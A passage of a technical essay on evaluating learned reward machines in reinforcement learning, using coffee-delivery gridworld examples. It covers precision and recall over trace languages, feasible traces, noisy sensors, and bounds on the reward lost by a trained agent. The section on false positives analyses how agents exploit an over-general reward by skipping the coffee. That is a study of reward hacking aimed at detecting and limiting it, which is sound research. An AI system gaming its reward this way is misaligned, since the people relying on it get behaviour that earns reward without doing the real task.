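A log of positive traces can prove that a model under-generalises, but not that it over-generalises. For example, if the system produced c n o and the recorder worked properly, S is wrong to reject it.

Suppose one office rewards agents only for delivering coffee, and another rewards them for any arrival at the office, but its agents have always fetched coffee first. Both offices can produce the same ten episodes. G's acceptance of n o is an error in the first office but correct in the second. A measure calculated only from the log and the model has the same inputs in both cases, so it must return the same precision, which is wrong for at least one of the offices.

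Assumptions about frequency can make an error more or less plausible. If agents in the second office skipped the coffee in 10% of episodes, ten episodes would contain no example of this about 35% of the time, and a hundred would almost always contain one. A hundred episodes that all include coffee would therefore be good evidence against that office, but no evidence against one where agents could skip the coffee and never do.

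Artificial negative events have the same limit because they are generated from the same log. In the coffee log, n never directly follows another n, so a method that uses only the preceding label will treat a second n as impossible, although c n n o is a correct delivery. It will not rule out n o, because o directly follows n in c n o. Using a longer history lets it exclude an o directly after an initial n, but it then also excludes other unrecorded steps, whether or not they are correct.

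One real negative trace, in which the agent reached the office without coffee and received nothing, is enough to prove that G over-generalises. A larger sample gives an estimate of specificity for the kinds of failure it contains. Kloppenburg had no real negative traces and had to generate them, so the thesis's accuracy scores depend partly on how closely the generated traces resemble real failures.

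To estimate precision, an analyst can draw a random sample of traces that the model accepts and ask an expert which ones are correct. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 labelled traces give a margin of about ±14 percentage points at 95% confidence, for whatever distribution the sample came from. Anti-alignments are a better choice if the expert has time for only a few traces and the aim is to find an error. However, the share of anti-alignments that are wrong does not estimate precision, because they are selected for being unusual.

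If the system is a program the analyst can run, it can replace the expert. The analyst tries to make it perform n o and observes whether it rejects the attempt. Each query determines whether the system allows one trace, which can be a trace that ordinary use would never have produced.

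## Which traces to count for a reward machine

Precision and recall compare sets of accepted traces, but a reward machine outputs a number at every step rather than accepting or rejecting traces. Scoring a learned reward machine therefore requires first choosing which traces count as its language, and the same machine can look too permissive under one choice and too strict under another.

### Three possible languages

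Each symbol of the reward language is a pair, a label and a reward, and a sequence of pairs belongs to the language if the machine outputs exactly those rewards on those labels. For the coffee machine R, the sequence (c, 0)(o, 1) belongs and (c, 0)(o, 0) does not. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* shows how to build a DFA for this language by making all the machine's states accepting and adding one rejecting state. A pair with the right reward follows the machine's own transition, and a pair with the wrong reward leads to the rejecting state, which the DFA never leaves. R has three states, so its DFA has four.

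This construction works for any rewards, but its scores can't separate over-generalisation from under-generalisation. A deterministic machine outputs one sequence of rewards for each sequence of labels, so with three labels every machine accepts 3ⁿ traces of length n. R and H therefore accept equally many traces, which makes precision equal to recall at every length. Both are the share of label sequences on which the two machines give the same reward at every step.

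The completion language contains every trace in which the task is complete by the end, regardless of when the rewards arrive. The exact counts for R, G and S used this language. It suits machines that give a reward only once. For example, *FORM* (2025), which presents a method for learning reward machines that can transfer between tasks, assumes a reward of 1 only on transitions into the accepting state.

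The stopping language contains only the traces whose last label completes the task for the first time. It suits episodes that end at completion, like the ten in the coffee log.

At length five, the three languages give these scores:

| Language | G's precision | G's recall | S's precision | S's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Completion | 0.62 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
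| Stopping | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

G changes from a machine that only over-generalises to one that seems mainly to under-generalise. In the stopping language, G accepts a trace if its only o is the last label. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ such traces of length n, and all but one of them contain a c, so G's precision is 1 − 2^(−(n−1)). R accepts (n − 1)·2ⁿ⁻² traces, so G's recall is

(2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1) / ((n − 1)·2ⁿ⁻²).

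At length five these are 15/16 and 15/32.

G has low recall because it gives the reward too early. On o c o, for example, R gives the reward at the third label, but G has already given it at the first and stopped. Every false negative of G has a shorter false positive as a prefix. S makes the opposite error on c n o c o, its only false positive at length five. S gives the reward at the last label, but R would have given it at the third and stopped.

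A simple way to find the direction of an error is to run both machines on the same labels and compare their rewards at the first step where they differ. If H gives the higher reward at that step, the trace counts as over-generalisation, and if H gives the lower reward, it counts as under-generalisation. By this rule, G over-generalises on 121 of the 243 traces of length five and under-generalises on none, while S under-generalises on 33 and over-generalises on none. The rule also covers machines that output several different rewards. If the correct reward is 2 for strong coffee and 1 for weak coffee, a machine that gives 1 for strong coffee under-generalises, although accept-or-reject scores might count the delivery as correct.

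The stopping language can still be the right choice, depending on what ends an episode. In Parac and colleagues' training procedure, an episode ends when the environment signals it, when it reaches a step limit, or when the agent assigns a probability of at least one half that the machine has reached a final state. In the last case, a machine that gives reward too early also prevents the correct delivery that might have followed, so the missing traces are a real loss.

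Some tasks never finish. In a warehouse task from Shehab and colleagues, a robot repeatedly carries items from a pickup point to a drop-off point. The reward language fits a reward machine for a task like this, but the completion and stopping languages don't.

When rewards vary randomly, exact matching would reject almost every trace, so another adjustment is needed. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* counts a trace as consistent with a machine if every observed reward is within a fixed tolerance of the mean that the machine predicts. The tolerance can hide real differences. In a simplified version of the paper's mining example, selling gold earns 1 and selling platinum earns 1.1. With a tolerance of 0.05, a machine that predicts a mean of 1.05 for both would pass. The paper therefore assumes that noise never completely hides a difference between two mean rewards.

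### Goal, dead-end and incomplete traces

Sorting traces into only accepted and rejected is too coarse for tasks that an agent can fail permanently. Parac and colleagues use three classes: goal traces, where the task is complete; dead-end traces, where it has failed permanently; and incomplete traces, where it is still open. A machine is valid for a trace if it ends in its accepting state on a goal trace, in its rejecting state on a dead-end trace, and in neither on an incomplete trace.

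The two-way table of errors then becomes a three-way table:

| | H reports a goal | H reports a dead end | H reports incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | correct | under-generalisation | under-generalisation |
| **Dead end** | over-generalisation | correct | over-generalisation |
| **Incomplete** | over-generalisation | under-generalisation | correct |

Parac and colleagues give a reward of 1 for completing the task, −1 for failing it permanently, and 0 if neither has happened. With these values, H's reward is too high in every cell marked over-generalisation and too low in every cell marked under-generalisation.

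A table that only distinguishes goals from everything else would omit two of the six errors. One is a missed failure, where H classifies a dead end as incomplete, and the other is a false alarm, where H classifies an incomplete trace as a dead end. Neither involves a goal, but both can cause errors on longer traces, since H may still reward a delivery that should no longer count after a missed failure, and will give no reward for any later delivery after a false alarm.

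Suppose stepping on a decoration (d) ruins the coffee task, and H works like R but ignores d. With four labels there are 64 traces of length three. If each trace keeps its class once the task has ended, 8 are goals, 36 are dead ends and 20 are incomplete. H classifies all the goals and incomplete traces correctly, but it classifies 34 dead ends as incomplete and the other two, d c o and c d o, as goals.

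H recognises none of the 36 failures and assigns the right class to only 28 of the 64 traces, or 44%. Its fault looks small if only goals are counted, because its precision is then 0.8, its recall 1 and its specificity 0.96. The average of the recalls for the three classes, a three-class version of the balanced classification rate, is 0.67. Parac and colleagues correct for class size in a similar way when they learn a machine, by weighting each example inversely to the number of examples in its class.

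If the environment ends the episode as soon as a decoration breaks, the traces d c o and c d o can never occur. H then never gives reward for a ruined delivery, and its only remaining error is the missing penalty.

### Transitions that the diagram leaves out

Diagrams of reward machines rarely show a transition for every label in every state, so we need to decide what a missing transition means before counting traces. The choice matters a lot for the k-tails model with k = 1 from the three coffee deliveries. Its start state has a loop on n and a transition on c, but no transition on o. Its second state has a loop on n and a transition on o, which completes the delivery, but no transition on c.

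If a missing transition means rejection, the model accepts only `n*cn*o`, and its recall in the stopping language is 4/32 at length five and 0.004 at length ten. If a missing transition instead means that the machine stays in its current state and gives zero reward, the same drawn machine is identical to R, and its recall is 1 at every length.

Both conventions are in use, sometimes within one paper. *Joint Inference* treats the missing transitions in its example diagram as loops with a reward of 0, but its faster, state-merging learner finishes by sending every missing transition to a sink state, whose output is fixed but arbitrary. Parac and colleagues keep the machine in its current state whenever none of the conditions for leaving that state holds.

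When a reward machine has no transition for an event, keeping it in its current state is the right default if the event doesn't matter to the task. For d, though, this default produces the machine in which breaking a decoration has no effect. Anyone reporting a score should therefore state the convention used for missing transitions, and anyone comparing two learners should apply the same convention to both unless each learner's output specifies its own.

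Shortening the traces can change the result just as much. Before learning, Parac and colleagues remove steps without any event, then merge identical neighbouring labels. In the coffee task this removes every n, so c n n o becomes c o. Without n, any trace with an o somewhere after a c must also contain a c directly followed by an o. S therefore accepts the same shortened traces as R, which gives it a recall of 1. An agent that passed every step to S, including those without events, would still receive no reward for c n o. The traces used for scoring need to be in the same form as the traces the machine will read in use.

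### Traces that the environment can produce

So far the counts have included every sequence of labels, possible or not. For reward machines, this can include many impossible sequences, because a label is formally a set of events that hold at the same step, and many combinations of events may never occur. The office world of Parac and colleagues has eight kinds of event, which give 2⁸ = 256 labels. On a map where no two marked places share a cell, only the eight single events and the empty set can occur. There are about 1.1 trillion sequences of five labels from the full set, but only 59,049 from these nine, and the walls and distances on the map rule out many of those.

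A feasible trace is one that some behaviour in the environment can produce. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* defines feasibility for sequences of environment states: at every step, some action must give the next state a probability above zero. A trace is feasible if it records the labels of such a sequence. *Joint Inference* calls these traces attainable and describes an automaton that accepts exactly this set:

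1. treat each state of the environment, such as a cell of the grid, as a state of the automaton, and make all of them accepting;
2. add a transition for every move with positive probability, marked with the label that the agent would observe;
3. make the automaton deterministic, since several neighbouring cells may have the same label.

Running this automaton alongside R and H restricts both languages to feasible traces. The analyst can then count true positives, false positives and false negatives as before.

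Take a corridor of three cells, with the coffee machine at one end, the office at the other and a blank cell between them. The agent starts in the blank cell, and at each step it moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. A trace includes the label of the starting cell, so it begins with n, and c and o are never next to each other. In the completion language, the scores change as follows:

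| | All traces, length 5 | Corridor, length 5 | All traces, length 10 | Corridor, length 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R accepts | 131 | 5 | 52,905 | 1,571 |
| G accepts | 211 | 25 | 58,025 | 2,851 |
| G's precision | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| S's recall | 0.76 | 0 | 0.78 | 0 |

S never gives a reward in this corridor, because the agent always crosses the blank cell between the coffee machine and the office. The same is true of any map where the two places are not adjacent. An agent trained with S would learn nothing from its rewards, but you could not tell this from S's recall of 0.78 over all traces of length ten.

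Counting only feasible traces can also remove errors. On a map where every route to the office passes the coffee machine, G and R agree on every feasible trace, so G's precision is 1. *Joint Inference* reports a real case like this, in which a simulated vehicle had to reach a destination while obeying right-of-way rules at intersections. In a typical run, the final inferred machine differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every attainable sequence. Scores over all sequences would have counted errors that the vehicle could never trigger.

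A feasible score applies only to the environment used to calculate it. G makes no errors when the coffee machine blocks the way to the office, but its precision at length five is 0.20 when the agent starts between the coffee machine and the office. If a reward machine is meant for several maps, the analyst should count every trace that is feasible on at least one of them. Parac and colleagues, for instance, train their agents on sets of ten random maps.

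The amount of computation needed depends on how well the labels identify the agent's position. In the corridor, each label belongs to one cell, so the deterministic automaton doesn't have to track several possible positions. For the general case, *Joint Inference* gives only an upper bound of 2^m states, where m is the number of states in the environment. For an office of 108 cells, that bound is about 3 × 10³². Simulated runs produce feasible traces with less computation, but the frequency of each trace depends on how the simulated agent moves. Counting all feasible traces equally gives a trace that needs a dozen unlikely slips the same weight as a direct delivery.

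A reward machine can also be right on every feasible trace and still not record everything the agent needs to remember. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that sees only the room it is in. It must fetch a key, use it to enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest correct reward machine has two states, which record whether the agent has visited the toilet. This machine predicts every reward, but it doesn't record whether the agent has the key, which the agent needs to know when it is in the corridor. Wu and colleagues therefore add a second automaton to predict what the agent will observe next. Precision and recall on feasible traces measure only whether the reward machine predicts rewards correctly, so they don't show whether it records the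 other information the agent needs.

### What recent papers report

Three papers from 2025 and 2026, and a fourth that first appeared in a shorter version in 2022, show how researchers evaluate learned reward machines. None reports precision or recall for a learned machine in its main experiments.

| Paper | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Parac and colleagues | return, which is the total reward of an agent trained with the machine |
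| *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* | cumulative reward, averaged over the last 100 episodes |
| Shehab and colleagues | recovery of the true machine up to renaming, number of candidates left, time and memory |
| Wu and colleagues | inference time, number of states, whether the agent reaches an optimal policy |

All four papers use artificial tasks whose correct machine the researchers know, so they could have calculated both ratios.

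Return is the measure closest to what users want, but it depends on everything else that affects training as well as on the machine's errors. Parac and colleagues found that ISA, the learner of small automata described earlier, performed well on three office tasks when the sensors were perfect. On a harder task, where the agent had to touch balls of four colours in order, it failed even without noise. They attribute this to their training setup, which gave ISA so many conflicting examples at once that it ran out of time. The low return in this case reflects a learner that did not finish, but a reader who saw only the learning curve could not rule out a machine that rewards the wrong behaviour.

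Recovering the true machine is a much stricter test. Shehab and colleagues infer both the machine and the meaning of the grid cells from an expert's behaviour. For a task of patrolling four rooms in order, the full data left 36 candidates, which differed only in the names of states and labels. An active version of the method, which chooses which histories to ask about, reached the same set in 96.6% of 30 trials with its larger sample of candidates and in 83.3% with the smaller one. These percentages don't measure how wrong the remaining candidates were in the other trials, where one might misjudge a single rare trace or half of all traces. Shehab and colleagues also note that requiring a unique machine up to renaming may be needlessly strict, since different machines can lead to the same optimal behaviour.

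Wu and colleagues concentrate on speed. On a 5×5 grid, their method inferred the correct automaton in 56.1 seconds, while two earlier methods timed out. They also report that, on a 25×25 grid with 1,000 traces, the full method produced a reward machine with 2 states, compared with 218 without the step that adds the second automaton's state to each observation. The larger machine is harder to read and took 65 times as long to infer, but its state count doesn't show whether it gives too much reward, too little or the right amount.

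Learners that accept only machines consistent with the recorded traces always agree with those traces perfectly, so this agreement is not a useful score. Parac and colleagues come closest to using the three-class table as a score. At the end of each episode, they calculate the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's belief assigns to the trace's true class. They consider learning a new machine when the average exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 55%. Errors in either direction increase this average, so it doesn't distinguish over-generalisation from under-generalisation.

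### Noisy labels

Parac and colleagues report the harmonic mean of precision and recall for sensors, not for the learned machine. In one experiment, the trained classifiers that detected events averaged 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. When detection is this unreliable, the reference and the learned machine process different traces, because the true events determine whether the task is complete but the learned machine receives only the detected ones.

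Even the correct machine then makes both errors. Suppose a coffee sensor is right 90% of the time, whether or not there is coffee, and the other sensors are perfect. On the delivery n c n n o, R fails to give the reward only if the sensor misses the coffee and gives no false alarm on the three blank steps before the office. The probability of that is 0.1 × 0.9³, so R gives the reward 93% of the time. On n n n n o, where the agent never fetched coffee, one false alarm in four steps is enough, and R gives the reward 34% of the time. After 20 blank steps, it would do so 88% of the time. If runs were split evenly between n c n n o and n n n n o, R would have a recall of 0.93 and a precision of 0.73 against the true events.

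Even an accurate sensor can be unreliable when it reports something rare. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, but only 2 of the 108 cells have coffee. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that the agent has found some is only 65%. Their agent therefore keeps a probability for each state of the machine instead of committing to one state after every detection.

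Wrong labels can even make a correct machine impossible. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu et al., 2022) describes an agent that mistakes a blank cell next to an office for the office itself. An agent that fetches coffee, enters the blank cell and then steps into the real office observes "office" twice and receives a reward of 1 the second time. If it can also stay in the blank cell for a step, for instance by walking into a wall, it observes the same labels but receives no reward. No deterministic machine that reads only these labels can give the correct reward in both cases. A learned machine with imperfect scores may therefore be as good as the labels allow, and a fair comparison would give R the same noisy labels.

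R isn't necessarily the best machine to use with such labels, either. Parac and colleagues compared their learned machines with a correct, handcrafted one on the coffee task, with noisy sensors for coffee, decorations and the office. Agents received more reward with the learned machines. The handcrafted machine goes straight from its start state to "delivered" if coffee and the office occur at the same step, so false detections keep adding to the agent's belief that it has finished. If they shift 0.14% of the remaining belief at each step, that belief reaches one half within 500 steps, the maximum episode length, and the episode ends early. According to Parac and colleagues, this belief builds up more slowly with the learned machines. The handcrafted machine has a precision and recall of 1 on the true labels, so no learned machine could have scored higher on either measure.

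## From language error to lost reward

The user of a reward machine wants to know how an agent trained on it will behave. High precision or recall is weak evidence about this, because training changes which traces the agent produces.

### Why training leads to false positives

Suppose the agent starts four moves from the office, and the shortest route there via the coffee machine takes ten. The episode ends when the agent first enters the office. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards, and with a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 1 after t moves is worth 0.95ᵗ at the start.

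The over-general machine G rewards any arrival at the office. The reward is 0.95⁴, or 0.81, for going straight there and 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, for completing the real task, so an agent that maximises its reward from G never fetches coffee.

The argument behind this example has three premises. Training moves the agent towards the traces that the machine rewards most. The machine rewards a false positive as much as a correct completion, apart from the discount. A false positive may take fewer moves, because it can skip part of the task. If some false positive earns more discounted reward than every correct completion, the optimal agent produces a false positive, however many other traces the machine classifies correctly.

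High average precision therefore does not limit the harm. The seven-state machine from the introduction, whose only false positives begin n n n o, has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.995 at length ten, compared with a precision of 0.91 for G. But if the direct route to the office has the labels n n n o, this machine also gives a reward of 0.81 for skipping the coffee, and the trained agent behaves exactly as it would with G.

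A more relevant measure weights each trace by how often the agent produces it. For a given policy (the agent's rule for choosing moves), the policy-weighted precision of H is the probability that R accepts a trace, given that H accepts it, and policy-weighted recall is the probability that H accepts a trace, given that R accepts it. Suppose an agent goes straight to the office in a share q of its episodes and delivers coffee in the rest. G's policy-weighted precision is then 1 − q. Every increase in q raises the reward from G and lowers this precision, so training pushes q to 1 and precision to 0. Policy-weighted recall is 1 until q reaches 1, where it becomes undefined because the agent makes no correct deliveries.

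A discount factor closer to 1 narrows the gap but does not make delivering coffee worth more than the direct route. With the factor of 0.99 that Parac and colleagues use in training, the direct route is worth 0.96 and the delivery 0.90. With no discount, the two are worth the same.

### False positives that are impossible or too costly

The third premise can fail. Many false positives are not feasible traces, and others take more effort than the real task. Three maps show the difference, all with a shortest delivery of ten moves:

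| Shortest route to the office without coffee | G pays for skipping coffee | G pays for delivering | Agent trained on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 moves | 0.81 | 0.60 | skips the coffee |
| 12 moves | 0.54 | 0.60 | delivers |
| none | – | 0.60 | delivers |

On the second map, the coffee machine stands on the shortest path and walking around it takes longer. G is harmless there, although it would still reward an agent that took the detour. Counting only feasible traces distinguishes the third map from the other two, but not the first from the second, so the analyst also needs to know how much reward is lost to each false positive.

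A simple check is to find the shortest false positive. A breadth-first search of the product automaton starts from the pair of start states, visits every pair reachable by one label, then by two, and so on, until it finds a pair in which H accepts and R rejects. If the program records how it reached each pair, it can recover the trace. The shortest false positive is o for G and n n n o for the seven-state machine. If the search ends without finding such a pair, H has no false positives.

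The one-label trace o gives little indication of effort, since the office may be four or forty moves away. The search should therefore also track the agent's position, so that each search state combines a cell, a state of R and a state of H. The office grid has 108 cells, and R and G have five reachable pairs of states, so there are at most 540 combinations with four moves each, which a computer can search almost instantly.

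The shortest feasible false positive also yields the most reward if all rewards are the same size and every move succeeds. Otherwise, a different false positive may yield more. For example, a reward of 2 after 12 moves is worth 1.08 after discounting, which is more than a reward of 1 after four moves. To find the false positive with the highest expected reward, a planning algorithm uses the same combined states and counts H's reward only on traces that R rejects. It repeatedly updates the highest expected reward obtainable from each combined state until the values converge.

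The analyst then compares the result with the highest-reward correct completion. If moves can fail at random, one policy may produce both kinds of trace, so this comparison is no longer enough to predict what the agent will do. The analyst can instead find the policy that maximises reward under H and calculate how often it ends in a false positive. Finding that policy requires only H and the environment, so if nobody has written R down, someone who knows the task can judge the resulting traces.

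These checks apply to one map at a time. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. G carries the same risk on the second and third maps, where one new door could make skipping the coffee worthwhile.

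On the third map, a learner biased toward small machines would omit coffee, as ISA would. As a remedy, Parac and colleagues point to earlier work that generates traces the learned machine accepts but the environment cannot produce, and adds them as negative examples. With the trace o as a negative example, the learner would have to include coffee. The method covers traces only up to a chosen length, and the right length depends on the task.

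### A bound that holds for every policy

The harm can be limited, but only if R and H agree under every policy the agent might adopt. Assume that each machine gives at most one reward per episode, between 0 and 1, when it marks the task complete. Let J_R(π) and J_H(π) be the expected discounted rewards that policy π receives from R and H. Let D(π) be the probability that π produces a trace on which the machines disagree, meaning that they give different rewards or give them at different steps.

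On a trace where they agree, the two rewards are equal. On any other trace, they differ by at most 1. Averaging over the traces that π produces gives

|J_R(π) − J_H(π)| ≤ D(π).

Now suppose that D(π) is at most ε for every policy. Let π_R be the best policy for R and π_H the best policy for H. Then:

- J_R(π_R) ≤ J_H(π_R) + ε, by the inequality above;
- J_H(π_R) ≤ J_H(π_H), because no policy earns more from H than π_H does;
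- J_H(π_H) ≤ J_R(π_H) + ε, by the inequality again.

Together these give J_R(π_R) − J_R(π_H) ≤ 2ε. An agent trained perfectly on H loses at most 2ε of the true reward.

The factor of 2 is necessary. Ignore discounting, and suppose that one route leads to a correct delivery in 55% of episodes and another in 45%. H fails to reward a correct delivery in 5% of episodes on the first route and wrongly gives a reward in 5% of episodes on the second. Both routes then have an average reward of 0.50 under H, so the agent may choose the worse one and lose 0.10, which is 2ε for ε = 0.05.

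Several papers use the same reasoning in other settings. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves for general reward functions that bounding the difference between two expected rewards also bounds the loss. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (2024) applies the argument to errors in an estimated model of the environment and adds a term for near-optimal planning. If an agent's training stops within α of the best reward available from H, the corresponding bound is 2ε + α. *RLAF* (2025), which trains agents on a reward learned from an automaton's feedback, relies on the accuracy of that reward twice, once for the trained policy and once for the policy it is compared with.

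The bound changes with the range of rewards. If a failed task earns −1, as in Parac and colleagues' work, two rewards can differ by 2, and the bound doubles to 4ε.

The proof also yields a more precise result, since each step uses only one direction of error. The loss is at most the sum of two probabilities:

- the probability that H pays less than R on a trace from π_R;
- the probability that H pays more than R on a trace from π_H.

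Under-generalisation therefore matters on the best agent's traces, and over-generalisation on the traces of the agent trained with H. For G on the first map, the first probability is 0 and the second is 1. The actual loss is 0.60, the full value of a delivery.

Disagreement between the machines does not always cause a loss. A machine that gives a reward of 0.5 for every delivery where R gives 1 disagrees with R on every completed task, so ε is 1, but the same policy is best for both. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) remove such differences by standardising reward functions before comparing them, so that the distance is unaffected by rescaling or by other changes that preserve the ranking of policies. They prove that this distance bounds the worst-case loss from above and below, including for agents that have not reached the optimum. A reward machine becomes an ordinary reward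 function once the state includes the machine's own state, so an analyst could apply this distance to R and H on the combined states used for planning.

### Why exploration data does not supply ε

If an agent explores at random and both machines are run on its traces, how often they disagree gives D only for the exploring policy, so it is not a reliable estimate of ε.

For the seven-state machine on the first map, suppose that only one sequence of four moves leads directly to the office. An agent that picks each of the four directions with equal probability takes this route in one episode out of 4⁴ = 256, so R and H disagree in 0.4% of exploratory episodes. Setting ε to this value would give an upper bound of 0.008 on the loss. But the trained agent takes the route every time, so the machines disagree in every episode and the loss is 0.60.

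Skalse and colleagues make the same objection to test sets in general. Good accuracy on a test set holds only for the distribution the test data came from, and optimising a reward necessarily changes that distribution.

An estimate from one policy carries over to another if the two behave similarly. If the trained policy makes no trace more than C times as likely as the exploring policy does, its disagreement rate is at most C times as high. In the example, C is 256, which gives an upper bound of 1, the correct value. For a fixed route of ten moves, C is 4¹⁰, or about a million. Even a million exploratory episodes without a disagreement would then give no useful guarantee, because the usual 95% upper bound on the exploring policy's rate is three in a million, and multiplying that by C gives more than 1.

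A lemma in *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) also covers traces for which no reasonable C exists, including those that never occur in the training data. It adds their total probability under the trained policy to the bound as a separate term. The lemma's main term grows with √C instead of C because it measures the error as a root mean square.

The theorem of Gleave and colleagues has a similar requirement. It bounds the loss by a distance between the two reward functions, multiplied by a constant K. This constant reflects how much more often the optimal policies make any particular move than the comparison data does. Even if the data covers all moves equally, K can be as large as the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is about 1.2 million for the 540 combined states of the coffee task. The bound is tightest when the data resembles the behaviour of the optimal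 policies, but Gleave and colleagues note that those policies are often impractical to compute.

Another response is to update the learned reward as the agent changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that when a language model is trained on a reward learned from people's preferences, a reward fitted to the original model's outputs becomes unreliable as training moves the model away from them. Its method periodically refits the reward, giving more weight to recorded outputs that the current model is more likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. Reweighting recorded traces would help a reward-machine learner in the same way, but it cannot supply a trace that never occurred, such as n n n o.

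If the true outcomes are visible, the most direct check is to run the trained agent. Its traces provide an estimate of the over-generalisation term of the bound, and G would fail in the first episode. The learner in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* corrects over-general machines this way, but this does not work when the machine is the only source of reward.

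The under-generalisation term is harder to estimate because it depends on the traces of an optimal agent, which nobody has trained yet. A person or existing program that already does the task well can serve as a demonstrator instead. The proof still works with the demonstrator in place of π_R, and it then limits how far the trained agent's reward can fall below the demonstrator's. Suppose H gives too little reward for 2 of 100 demonstrated deliveries and too much for 1 of 100 episodes by the trained agent. If training found the best policy for H, the agent's true reward is at most 0.03 below the demonstrator's, apart from sampling error.

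### When lost recall matters

An agent needs only one good way to complete a task, so the trained agent loses nothing if H rejects most correct traces but accepts one of the best. If H rejects every correct trace that the agent can produce, the agent cannot earn a reward for completing the task. The loss from under-generalisation alone is the difference in value between the best correct trace and the best correct trace that H accepts.

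The under-general machine S pays only if the agent enters the office directly from a coffee machine. Suppose there are two coffee machines. The best delivery uses the first and takes ten moves, but it crosses a blank cell before the office. The second stands next to the office, and a delivery from it takes 14 moves. As on the second map above, reaching the office without coffee takes 12 moves. The table also includes a machine with both faults, which rewards an agent that arrives without coffee or directly from a coffee machine, but rejects deliveries that cross a blank cell:

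| Machine | Pays for no coffee | Pays for first coffee machine | Pays for second coffee machine | True reward of trained agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0 |
| G | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Both faults | 0.54 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.60 |

With S, the agent only has to make the extra four moves, and with G it loses nothing. In the machine with both faults, the false negative removes the delivery that would have been worth more than the false positive, so the agent skips the coffee and loses all its reward. The harm from over-generalisation can therefore depend on recall, and an analyst who examines the two errors separately may miss this dependence.

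A temporary loss of recall can also correct itself if the learner keeps collecting traces. A randomly moving agent breaks decorations more often than it delivers coffee. When Parac and colleagues gave every example the same weight, their first learned machine recognised this failure but no completed task. The agent still learned to avoid the decorations, which made its later traces more informative. Giving successful traces more weight made learning faster and more stable.

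Shehab and colleagues allow for harmless differences between machines by looking for the smallest machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, meaning it leads to the same optimal policy in the given environment. By that standard, G is as good as R on the second map, but the machine with both faults is not.

### Experiments that compare trained agents

Hsiung and colleagues also measured how errors affect reward. Their method, REMAP, had learned 100 machines for each of 14 tasks, four in the office and ten in CraftWorld, a simplified version of Minecraft. They trained ten agents on each learned machine, or 1,000 per task, and compared them with 100 agents trained on the true machine.

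The agents trained for 200,000 steps in the office and two million in CraftWorld, with a discount factor of 0.9. Hsiung and colleagues judged from the learning curves that the policies were optimal by halfway through training, and averaged the reward per step over the second half. They define regret as this average for the true machine minus the average for the learned machines. As the teacher tested each proposed machine on more sequences, regret fell to zero on all 14 tasks.

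The share of exactly correct machines approached 100% over the same range, and an exactly correct machine causes no regret. The result therefore shows that the loss disappears once the learner finds the right machine, but not how much reward an agent loses when the machine is slightly wrong. An average over 100 machines can also hide a complete failure. In the ten-move coffee task, an agent trained on R earns 0.10 per step, and an agent trained on G earns nothing from R. If 99 of the learned machines were correct and one was G, the average regret would be only 0.001 per step.

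The paper's description also doesn't specify whether the true machine or the learned one supplies the reward for the learned policies. The choice makes a large difference for over-general machines. An agent that walks straight to the office earns 0.25 per step from G. Its regret would be 0.10 if scored by R but −0.15 if scored by G, which would make the faulty machine look better than the correct one.

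Parac and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the machines more directly, in a task that requires both coffee and mail, by changing the learner's total penalty for leaving examples unexplained. With totals of 100 and 200, the learner produced machines so compact that agents trained on them did not complete the task reliably. Larger totals gave better average results but more variation between runs. Comparing each compact machine with the correct one would show how often it gave its own agent too much reward and how often it gave a successful agent too little, and therefore which kind of error caused the failures.
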